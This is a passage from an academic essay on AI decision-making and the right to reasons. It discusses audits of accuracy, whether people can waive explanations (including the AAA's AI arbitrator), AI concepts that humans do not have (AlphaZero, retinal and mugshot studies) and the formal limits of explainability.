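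Suppose the auditors get 10 per cent of claims wrong and check 10,000 decisions by each of three networks. Network A makes no mistakes. Network B makes 500 mistakes, independent of the auditors' mistakes. Network C learned from files that the same auditors decided, and it reproduces all their answers, including the wrong ones.

| Network | Real mistakes | Disagreements with the auditors |
| --- | --- | --- |
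| A | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 1,400 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 |

The audit correctly puts A ahead of B, but it puts C, the worst of the three, at the top. A network that copied its judges' prejudices would therefore score better than one that was free of them. The agency could reduce the problem by looking again at any case that produces a disagreement, perhaps by sending a doctor to examine the claimant. People can often recognise a right answer that they wouldn't have found themselves, and the closer look would show that A was right. Network C would produce no disagreements to investigate, so people outside the audit team would also need to examine a random sample of cases afresh.

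A track record can therefore still be evidence that a system is reliable, even when the system is better than everyone who assesses it, if events eventually reveal the right answer or if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Some judgements can never be checked in either way. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes, which would allow it to forecast floods but not to decide what punishment a burglar deserves.

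Assessment also depends on people continuing to form their own opinions. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) points out that diagnostic systems increasingly give doctors a conclusion before they have reached one. Medical schools have responded with courses on appraising the output, but Hanhart and Zohar note that these extend a kind of training that has not improved diagnostic accuracy. A hospital could instead have some doctors read a sample of scans before they see the system's answers, and the welfare agency could do the same with its auditors. If the auditors always saw the network's answer first, many would agree with it, and the number of disagreements would fall however many mistakes the network made.

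## Whether a person can give up the right to reasons for a more accurate decision

A hospital tells a patient that her doctor misses 12 in every 100 tumours of the kind she may have, and that an AI system misses 6 but nobody can explain its findings. She asks for the system anyway, and most people would let her have it. If a court offered a man accused of burglary an opaque AI judge that made half as many mistakes as human judges, he might accept too, yet many people would still doubt that the court should use it. If consent is enough in either case, premise 4 of the numbered argument, that nobody can waive the duty to give reasons, is false.

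The patient is deciding about her own body. She can ignore the system's finding or refuse the operation, and later tests will often show whether the finding was right. The defendant did not choose to be in court, and he can't decline a prison sentence. The court punishes him in the public's name, and nobody may ever find out whether it was right. Because its mistakes may never be discovered, he also has less reason to believe the claim about the opaque judge's mistakes.

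### Why a person might be free to choose

If a right protects its holder's interests, she should be able to give it up for something that serves those interests better. Vredenburgh bases the right to reasons on an interest of this kind, informed self-advocacy. Forbidding the exchange would also be hard to reconcile with the idea that giving people reasons shows them respect, because it would treat the patient as unable to judge what is good for her.

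Waiver also lets each claimant decide what a reason is worth to her, which avoids the problem that an agency would decide this for everyone under the break-even test. In the earlier example, the network's two-point advantage in accuracy was worth £120 to someone for whom a mistake would do £6,000 of harm. Such a claimant could choose the points score if she valued reasons at more than £120, or the network if she valued them at less.

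The law already lets people give up similar rights. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), which strengthened British patients' right to hear about the risks of treatment, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a patient may decline to discuss those risks with her doctor. But she can still ask about them later, because the doctor has the information. A patient who chose the opaque system could not get an explanation later, because nobody has one.

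Defendants in US federal courts can give up trial by jury and have a judge decide alone. This is a poor precedent for giving up reasons, since a judge sitting alone must state findings of fact if either side asks, and a jury need not. It does show that a waiver may need other people's agreement, because the prosecutor and the judge must both consent. The US Supreme Court held in *Singer v. United States* (1965) that a defendant has no constitutional right to insist on a trial without a jury.

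Commercial arbitration is a closer model. Companies often agree to let a private arbitrator settle their disputes, and England's Arbitration Act 1996 lets them agree to do without reasons. If they do, they also lose the chance to appeal to a court on a point of law. But they cannot give up a fair procedure, because whatever they agree, the Act lets them challenge an award for serious irregularity, such as an arbitrator's refusal to hear one side.

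In the South African case that ITWeb describes, a trainee drafted the award from the arbitrator's own views. The appeal court accepted that the parties could agree to such help by implication, but said that "in no circumstances" could an assistant take over the decision. The former trainee, now a lawyer, thinks that parties who know what they are agreeing to can always give AI a larger part, but the ruling does not clearly support him if the AI made the decision.

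The Quebec court that annulled an award over its invented authorities similarly allowed arbitrators to use AI for help but not to let it drive the decision, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, traces the ruling to the principle that parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide. The ruling leaves open what would happen if both parties had knowingly chosen an AI.

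A person who explicitly consents to a fully automated decision under Article 22(2)(c) of the GDPR does not give up that article's safeguards, such as human review. Her right to an explanation comes mainly from another article, on access to data, and her consent does not remove it. She can also withdraw her consent. According to the regulation's preamble, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, for example with a public authority, so a welfare agency could hardly rely on it.

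### The AI arbitrator

Businesses can already agree to let AI consider their dispute first. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. The association trained it on past construction awards (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the association's home page, the AI arbitrator now also takes some commercial cases.

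Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500 and both sides must agree to the process. If the other side refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes through the association's traditional process if the parties had already agreed to bring it there. By agreeing, both sides consent to have the AI arbitrator make "a preliminary decision". The AI arbitrator summarises their claims and evidence, and they check the summaries. It also picks a human arbitrator from the association's list, whom either side can challenge for bias. It then drafts an award, which can include damages, with "brief reasoning". The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part, and signs the result. After that, the parties can ask the human arbitrator to correct only clerical and calculation errors.

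The parties therefore do not give up reasons. They may get more of them than in an ordinary American arbitration, where the award often states only the result. But they cannot see clearly whether the arbitrator or the AI did the reasoning. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page states that a human always decides the case, but also that the parties never see the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award. Under the rules, the parties also promise not to call the arbitrator as a witness in court, so they would have trouble finding out if he had signed the draft after reading it for ten minutes.

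Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* (2026) criticises the association for publishing no firm guidance on how closely the human must review the draft. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's claimed cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent must therefore have been largely projections at that point.

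### What other people lose

Lazar holds that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, so a claimant cannot release an agency from the whole duty. The reasons she receives also help other people. If the network gives less weight to letters from one hospital, a claimant who waived her reasons will not discover this, and other patients of that hospital will keep losing their claims.

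An agency could meet much of this objection by letting the claimant give up only the reasons for her own result. The agency would still publish the network's purpose and test results, and caseworkers would decide a random sample of claims from scratch, including claims from people who had waived their right to reasons. That could reveal the fault with the hospital even if all its patients had waived the right.

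This works less well for the burglary trial. The public wants to know why this man is in prison, and if he goes free, the victim wants to know why. They cannot learn this from statistics about other defendants. When two companies have a dispute over a leaking roof, hardly anyone else needs to know why one of them won, which helps explain why the law gives the companies so much freedom to go without reasons.

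### When refusing is too costly

Vredenburgh's right applies to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, so consent to give it up is likely to be least free where the right matters most. Suppose the network decides a disability claim within a week and caseworkers take nine months. A claimant who is behind on her rent will choose the network, however much she values reasons.

A choice between bad options can still be valid. A patient who will die without an operation can consent to it. But the surgeon did not cause her illness, whereas the agency may have caused the delay, since it decides how many caseworkers to employ. Consent is suspect if the agency has made the alternative slow, or left it slow when it could afford to do better. If the delay comes from a real shortage that the agency is trying to fix, the claimant's choice looks more like the patient's, and refusing her the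 network would only make her wait.

The same worry arises when people consent long before any dispute. According to Quinn Emanuel, parties can agree to the AI arbitrator before or after a dispute arises. Agreeing in advance is unobjectionable for two building firms with lawyers. But Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects the tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, and in those disputes the agreement is often a clause in standard terms that few people read. A law could require people to choose after the dispute has arisen, when they know what is at stake.

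### When everyone else has waived

Each waiver can make reasons harder to get for people who still want them. Suppose the route that gives reasons costs the agency £600,000 a year to keep open, plus £40 a claim. With 10,000 claims, the average cost is £100 a claim. If 9,000 people switch to the network, the average for the remaining claims rises to £640, and somebody will propose closing the route.

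Although the cost per claim on the reasoned route rises, the agency's total spending falls. If the network costs £10 a claim, spending drops from £1,000,000 to £730,000, so the agency can keep the reasoned route open and still save £270,000. The route disappears only if the agency chooses to close it to save another £630,000, and a legislature can forbid that.

Money can't preserve skill as easily. Several respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, wondered whether patients would still have a meaningful choice in future. One asked what would happen if AI reports on scans became normal and people could no longer read scans themselves. To preserve that skill, a hospital would have to keep some doctors reading scans without AI, which it might do anyway to check the system.

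Letting defendants choose creates a further problem in a criminal court, because the choice is evidence of guilt or innocence. Innocent defendants have good reason to want the more accurate, opaque judge, and guilty ones to avoid it. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that 18 of the 20 innocent defendants but only 20 of the guilty ones choose the opaque judge. Of the 62 defendants left before human judges, 60 are guilty. Human judges would learn to expect that anyone who asked for reasons was guilty, so an innocent defendant would take a serious risk by asking. The court could tell its judges to ignore the choice, but they would still know that every defendant before them had chosen a human judge.

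American plea bargaining is a warning that a right can fall out of use when people benefit from giving it up. Defendants who plead guilty usually get lighter sentences than those convicted at trial, and only about 2 per cent of federal defendants now go to trial, although all of them have the right to a jury.

### Consenting to something nobody can describe

A person who waives reasons normally knows roughly what she would have been told, but nobody knows what the patient choosing the opaque system would have been told. She knows that, on average, the system misses 6 tumours in 100 and the doctor misses 12. Suppose that 5 patients in 100 have a rare form of the disease, and that the system misses 40 per cent of their tumours while the doctor misses 20 per cent. These averages could still be correct, but the system would be the worse choice for her if she were one of the five. The hospital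 can publish results for separate groups, but only for groups that somebody has thought to test.

*Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2022) argues that consent to an unpredictable system requires a right to an explanation afterwards. On the usual account, consent is valid if a competent person gives it voluntarily after a reasonable explanation of what will happen. Companies that use machine learning cannot give a complete explanation beforehand, because they don't know which data the system will use or what it will infer. Agreeing to a risk one cannot describe may still be consent, but Kim and Routledge think it is not good enough.

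Kim and Routledge therefore treat consent as an invitation to trust. A company that asks for consent commits itself to behaving properly when something unforeseen happens, and people need evidence of that commitment. Kim and Routledge think a company's readiness to explain itself later is that evidence. People harmed by the system would be entitled to an explanation that shows who must put things right and that forms part of a proper apology. Other people could ask how the company had used their data, so that they could decide whether to keep trusting it. Kim and Routledge compare this with a patient who lets a surgeon remove some tissue. If researchers later find a use for it, she should be able to refuse.

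If Kim and Routledge are right, giving up the later explanation undermines the consent that was supposed to justify giving it up. But they also call a readiness to explain a fitting sign of good faith that is "perhaps not exhaustive", so there may be other signs. A hospital could offer independent audits, compensation and a second diagnosis by a doctor who does not see the system's answer. Kim and Routledge reply that a promise of compensation is not much use to someone who can't tell whether she has been wronged. The second diagnosis would partly answer this, since it could reveal an error without explaining it.

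Their argument is also narrower than their title suggests. They accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an institution does not need someone's consent. A welfare agency decides claims under a statute and normally needs no consent to do so, so the claimant's right to reasons has to rest on something else, such as self-advocacy.

### A right to refuse the machine

If a patient may give up reasons to get a more accurate decision, perhaps she may also choose a less accurate decision that comes with reasons. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to keep AI out of their diagnosis and treatment planning. They reason that doctors help patients work out what they want, that AI systems can be opaque and biased, and that people may rationally worry about what AI will do to society. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment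 planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects this defence of it, because it would require hospitals to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This is a good objection, since a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds does not have to show that her religion is reasonable.

British patients can refuse treatment for any reason. But *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* notes that medical professionals decide how laboratories process samples, so it is less clear that a patient could stop AI from analysing her slides. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

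Such a right is expensive if someone must keep doctors available who can work without AI. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* finds claims of this sort less compelling than objections based on privacy or a lack of human oversight. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a clinically reasonable alternative. Together, these positions would let the right lapse as hospitals come to depend on AI, unless the patient objected on grounds such as privacy or a lack of human oversight.

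In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) propose a possibly cheaper option, which is to entitle patients to a second opinion, though not necessarily from a doctor. A second opinion from a different company's system could catch some mistakes, but it would not help a patient who wants to understand why she is ill.

### What would make a waiver valid

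The replies to the objections amount to a set of conditions:

1. The person can refuse and still get a competent decision with reasons, within a reasonable time, and nobody holds the refusal against her.
2. She chooses separately for each decision, once she knows what is at stake, and not by accepting standard terms.
3. She learns how often each procedure goes wrong, including for people like her as far as anyone has tested, and that nobody will be able to explain the result.
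4. If she loses, she can have a person decide the case afresh and give reasons.
5. Independent auditors go on checking the system and publish what they find.
6. The decision mainly concerns the person who consents, and nobody else needs the reasons in her case.

The fourth condition somewhat reduces accuracy, because the person who decides afresh will sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one. It is still worth having, because without it a claimant who has evidence that the system got her case wrong would have no way to have that evidence considered.

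The patient's waiver can meet all six conditions if her hospital keeps its doctors in practice. Two companies can meet them easily, and might reasonably drop the fourth, as English arbitration law largely lets them. The disability claimant's waiver could qualify if the agency paid for a prompt alternative that gives reasons, though it would be safer to let the network only award benefits and leave refusals to people. The defendant's waiver fails the sixth condition, and it is doubtful that it meets the first because of what judges would infer. A court could still let an opaque AI judge acquit him, much as a jury can acquit without giving reasons, and require a human judge to explain any conviction.

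## AI judgments that rest on concepts humans do not have

Suppose researchers learned to read every step inside the welfare agency's neural network. If it had marked the claimant down because of her hospital, they could tell her so. But they might find that it had responded to a pattern that was common to hundreds of refused files and matched no illness, kind of letter or anything else people had a word for. They would then know exactly what caused her refusal but be unable to explain it to her.

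When a network processes a file, each of its layers turns the file into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. They treat the list as a point in a space that has one dimension for each number. A direction in this space is a set of weights *v*, and multiplying the weights by the activations *z* shows how far along the direction a file lies:

*v* · *z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + *v*₃*z*₃ + …

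A non-human concept is a direction that sorts cases reliably but matches no human category. If the files with the highest totals all belong to wheelchair users, the direction matches a concept people already have. A non-human concept must also sort cases in a way that is useful for some task, such as predicting who can work, because a line drawn at random would also divide the files.

Much of what neural networks learn resembles concepts that humans already have. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. They found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, warn that such matches can mislead.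 In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name, because what the unit responds to probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) investigated whether AlphaZero had chess concepts that humans lack and whether humans could learn them.

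AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For each starting position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several worse lines that its search had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and looked for a direction that scored the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every step *t*:

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

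Here *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along the worse one. Keeping the sum of the weights small makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves, so that any concept they found would have emerged late in training.

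The researchers next tested whether another player could learn the concepts. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move less than a fifth of the time on positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

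They then tested for novelty by trying to reconstruct each remaining direction from the activations that grandmasters' games produced, and again from those that AlphaZero's own games produced. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed a further 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates survived both tests. The novelty test is indirect, because a pattern can be rare in grandmasters' games even though some grandmasters know the idea.

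The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results do not show how each named player did.

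| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the teaching and 47 per cent after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. With that pawn advanced, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice would otherwise lose. The player who trained on this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

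Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and a study of four players cannot show much more than that. Each player saw different concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The player who improved most had started with a score of zero and so could not have done worse. Nobody took the second test without first being taught the concepts, so the players might have improved only because they had learned to expect strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who are always looking for unobvious ideas.

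A chess blogger also suggests in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that the grandmasters may already have had the concepts and that AlphaZero may have beaten them at calculation. Strong players often recognise an idea on the board but reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later. The researchers' own account is compatible with this explanation. They describe their example as a combination of known strategies in an unusual setting, and admit that it is not immediately clear what makes the positions one concept.

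If AlphaZero only calculates further than people do, someone can give the reasons for any of its moves in ordinary words by playing out the line, however long that takes. If it has a concept that people lack, the study suggests that examples may be the best way to convey it. A welfare adviser might learn to recognise the agency's hidden pattern by studying forty files, but could not explain it in a letter to the claimant.

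### What doctors and judges had not noticed

In 2018 Google researchers reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra et al. (2020) recall that their colleagues' guesses about how the network did it ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. To find out, the team built a similar network, which classified 82.9 per cent of photographs correctly.

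The researchers hypothesized that the network detected a pattern that arises only in people with two X chromosomes. They tested it on eye photographs of 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome and no Y, and dropped the idea when the network classified 33 of them as female. They also covered parts of each photograph with grey squares to see which parts affected the result. This drew their attention to the place where blood vessels enter the eye, and they found that the angle between certain vessels tends to differ between men and women.

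They then taught people to use that angle. In an online quiz with a tutorial and 50 practice images, 210 people averaged 54 per cent on the test, and the best scored about 70. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network must also use features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us". But features can be unknown without being inconceivable. The network may add up dozens of faint differences, each of which a person could name but could not judge by eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* partly supports this, reporting that a formula combining nameable features, such as vessel angles and colour, reached an AUROC of 0.779. The rest is still unexplained, and a 2026 study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, notes that the features responsible for these predictions are still elusive.

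Predictions of race caused more alarm. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists could not do. Later work found that some of the signals were ordinary. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks learned to predict age and sex from ultrasound films of the heart, and could still do so with films from another hospital. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well, and they seemed to infer race from other characteristics that were more common in one group. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the information about race in heart scans to parts of the picture outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin and flaws in the image. A pattern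 that seems to rest on concepts humans do not have may be one that people could understand but have not looked for.

In a 2024 study, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan developed a way to look for concepts that humans do not have. They trained a network to predict, from a defendant's police photograph alone, whether a judge in North Carolina had jailed him before trial. The photograph accounted for up to half of the variation in the judges' decisions that their algorithms could predict. Race, age and the facial features that psychologists already knew about explained only part of the photograph's effect.

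Ludwig and Mullainathan then used software that generates realistic artificial faces. They altered a face step by step until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell, and showed people the resulting pairs. People learned to tell which face the network gave the higher chance of jail, and described the difference in their own words. Their descriptions included how well-groomed the person looked and how full or heavy the face was. Other people rated real photographs for both features. Judges had jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often.

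The network predicted what judges would decide, not who would commit a crime, so the hidden factor was influencing the judges' decisions. None of them would have given grooming as a reason for jailing someone. Now that the factor has a name, a defence lawyer can raise it, and a court can check whether grooming still influences its judges.

### Inventing words for a model's concepts

If no existing word fits a model's concept, people could coin one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that human language has always dealt with new ideas this way, and that researchers who insist on existing words will keep mistaking a machine's concepts for their own. A useful new word has to be general enough to apply to many cases and specific enough to be informative. Learners also have to be able to grasp the concept it names, which is why the AlphaZero researchers chose champions as pupils.

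One objection is that a long description in ordinary words would work as well as a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this might be possible, but compare it to talking about houses without the word "house". The objection is stronger for a claimant than for researchers, because she needs to understand one refusal and won't be discussing the concept every day. Others expect the problem to disappear as larger models come to share more human concepts, but Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap is likely to widen once machines can do things people can't.

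Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried the method on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, until a request using it produced, say, a single-sentence answer. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the reply, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way.

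The model's long descriptions of the new words passed this test fairly well. Across seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words produced on average 92 per cent of the intended change in behaviour, and the descriptions produced 83 per cent. Single-word synonyms did much worse. Gemma's synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer was the odd choice "lack", but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" still cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a larger Google model from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would understand "a lack answer" as a request for a short answer, and Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

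These experiments show that a word can reliably have one effect on a model and mean something else to the person reading it. If a language model writes a letter of reasons, an ordinary English word in it might therefore not mean what the claimant takes it to mean. The experiments are less informative about alien concepts, since the researchers mostly picked concepts that people already had, such as brevity, and taught them to the model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) extends the method as an efficient way to control models. Neither group of researchers tried to teach people an unfamiliar concept, as Schut and colleagues did.

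Still, a new word could be useful before anyone fully understood it. Suppose the agency called the hidden pattern in its refused files "brindle". Telling a claimant "we refused your claim because your file is brindled" would be an insult. But the agency could count brindled files, publish how often it refuses them, and notice that one hospital produces three times as many as any other. Advisers could collect examples and argue about them. That might eventually give the word a meaning people could use, or show that the pattern mainly reflected which hospital a file came from.

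### Teaching the concept or checking the result

When an AI system uses a concept that humans do not have, the effect on the right to reasons depends on whether people can learn the concept and, if they can't, whether they can check the judgements that rest on it.

When people can learn a concept, premise 3 is false, because the institution can give the real reason once the research and teaching are done. The claimant need not learn the concept herself, since under premise 2 an adviser can understand it on her behalf. The agency would have to pay for the research and teaching, and until they were done it would be refusing people for reasons it could not give. A defender of the right can fairly say that the agency should finish that work before it uses the network to refuse anyone.

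The agency would also have to show that the concept it teaches is the one the network uses. Robbins doubts that anyone can show this. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), he compares an explanation of a network with a translation from a language nobody knows, which could be very bad without anyone being able to tell. But people can test a translation without knowing the original language by acting on it. If a cook follows a translated recipe and gets the right cake, the translation is probably good. Putting a model's description of a word back into the prompt is a test of this kind. So is an experiment in the 2023 version of the AlphaZero paper, in which Schut and colleagues pushed the network's activations along the direction for a known chess theme and found that it solved more puzzles on that theme.

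When AI judgments rest on concepts that nobody can learn, Robbins distinguishes outputs that people can verify from outputs that they can't. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can confirm or refute the result. Players can judge a chess move by whether it wins the game. Robbins argues that an explanation has no ethical value in such cases, because the doctor already has all the control she needs. He accepts that it may have scientific value, since an unexpected feature could suggest something new about skin cancer.

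His argument works best when somebody carries out the check. Doctors biopsy moles that the software flags, but when it calls a mole harmless, the patient usually goes home and may learn of a mistake too late. A knowledgeable doctor who knew why the software had cleared the mole might have overruled it. Hospitals that rely on verification therefore also need to check some of the reassuring results.

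When somebody checks an individual result, the check can supply the reason for the decision, as the test results do in the sepsis example. If a physiotherapist watches the claimant walk sixty metres without difficulty, the agency can refuse her claim on that ground, and she can reply that she could not do it again the next day. If the agency can check only the network's overall accuracy across many cases, she has much less to respond to, because a good average record gives her no reasons about her own case.

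Outcomes cannot settle some judgements, such as who is the best candidate for a job, which Robbins calls "ideals". Even if the person appointed does well, someone else might have done better. Hiring committees argue about which achievements should count, and on Robbins's view people need to evaluate that argument. A program that points to a criterion adds nothing unless somebody can say why the criterion matters. The same is true of a system that ranks prisoners by what they deserve, or families by the fairness of their claims. If its ranking rested on a concept that people could not learn, nobody could tell whether the concept was a moral discovery or a prejudice.

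Unlike desert, very long-run effects are a matter of fact, but people learn the facts too late to use them in the decision. Suppose a superhuman system recommends one site for storing nuclear waste over another because of what it predicts for the year 2600, and its prediction rests on a concept that geologists can't learn. They could check its forecasts for the next ten years, and accurate ones would be some evidence that it is reliable. But a system that correctly predicts small changes in groundwater over a decade could still be wrong about an earthquake in four centuries. The people who live near the site would have to take the recommendation on trust.

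The right to reasons is strongest in these cases because, as with sentencing, nobody can show that withholding reasons leads to fewer mistakes. The system could still be useful if it offered arguments that people could follow and judge for themselves. If a committee found one of the system's moral arguments convincing, it would be basing its decision on that argument, much as it might adopt a point from a philosophy book.

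One system can fall into several of these categories, and a case can move between them. Dieck and colleagues could teach people the angle of the blood vessels but not whatever else the network used, and anyone can check the network's answer against the patient's records. If the mugshot study had ended before people were shown the artificial faces, its network would have seemed to use a concept humans do not have. These classifications are therefore provisional, and an agency that calls a pattern unteachable should have to show how hard it tried to teach it.

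### When the law lists the grounds

Laws often control which factors may count in a decision. Some forbid particular factors, as American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion or sex. Others list the only factors permitted. A benefit statute might name ten activities, such as walking and dressing, and allow the agency to consider only the claimant's ability to do them. Officials can check a named factor against either kind of list, but they can't do this if the network refuses claims because of a factor that nobody can name.

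Removing race or the hospital's name from the data wouldn't solve this. Robbins points out that the system may rely on a combination of details that nobody would recognise as a proxy, and he concludes that no explanation could rule out such proxies. Even routine measurements can reveal race. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that software could distinguish Black from White patients from vital signs alone, with an AUROC of 0.74.

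But auditors can test the results without understanding the factors. Suppose they identify 1,000 claimants from each of two ethnic groups who are all entitled to the benefit, and the network refuses 60 from one group and 120 from the other. The agency then knows that something is wrong. To find out whether the unnamed pattern is responsible, its engineers could cancel the corresponding direction in the network's activations and run the files again. If the gap almost disappears, they have found the proxy, although they still can't say what it represents.

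Engineers can also test whether a model's activations contain information about race. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports such a test on models that measure the density of breast tissue. When retrained to predict race, the models were right in 73 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 86.7 per cent for a model built for that purpose. This doesn't show that the original models used race to measure density, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Comparing results between groups gives better evidence of harm.

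Robbins therefore seems to underrate what people can find out about an opaque system. The list of forbidden factors is short, and an agency can test for each of them. But it needs to know each claimant's ethnicity, religion and so on, which many agencies do not record. Somebody also has to find out whether a gap has an innocent cause, as with the hospital that treated the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak.

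A list of permitted factors is much harder to satisfy by testing. The agency would have to show that the unnamed pattern is none of the countless things the statute leaves out, and no tests could rule out all of them. The agency could reply that the pattern is only evidence about a listed factor. If the pattern predicts whether people can walk fifty metres, the agency is still deciding about walking, just as it would be if it relied on an experienced doctor's hunch.

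This is a good reply as long as someone can check whether the claimant can walk, and the check overrides the pattern when they disagree. Otherwise the pattern might work by detecting poverty, since poor people are more likely to be disabled. The network would then be fairly accurate overall but would refuse a woman because she lives in a rich district, which the statute forbids anyone to consider. A judge who used such a pattern to sentence someone would have no comparable reply. Sentencing rules specify which facts may lengthen a prison term, and no examination of the prisoner could show whether a pattern without a name was evidence of one of those facts.

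## Whether laypeople can still be given explanations they understand

Even a network that used only ordinary concepts, such as the age of a letter or how long someone can sit, might combine thousands of them in a way that nobody could understand. The claimant needs an explanation that includes only factors that really produced her refusal. It also has to be short enough for her to understand, and useful for correcting a mistake, planning ahead or appealing.

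An agency can easily meet one or two of these requirements. A printout of every calculation in the network would be true, but she couldn't read it. "Your figure was below our cut-off" is true and short, but it gives her nothing to act on. A page about desk work is short, and she could act on it, but if the network lowered her score because of her hospital, the page is false and she would waste her effort.

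### Why larger models may be harder to explain

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives a reason to expect this conflict to get worse. Too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can usefully contain, but model size has no such limit. As models grow, an explanation of the same length has to leave out more and becomes less faithful to the calculation it describes. Pictures can hold more than text, but that only delays the problem. Sarkar concludes that explanations will probably never keep up with model complexity.

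Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must give a different answer from the model for at least one input. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler rule that stands in for the model, and measures a rule's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out. If the simpler rule agreed with the model on every input, its program would also be a program for the model, so the model would be no more complex than the rule.

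A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the agency reduces each file to ten yes-or-no answers, which makes 1,024 possible files. A rule awards or refuses the benefit for each file, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. If letters of explanation have at most 20 words, from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are only about 10⁶⁰ possible letters, and almost every rule has no letter that describes it exactly. For more than 99 per cent of the rules, someone applying even the best letter would get the wrong result for at least 24 per cent of the files.

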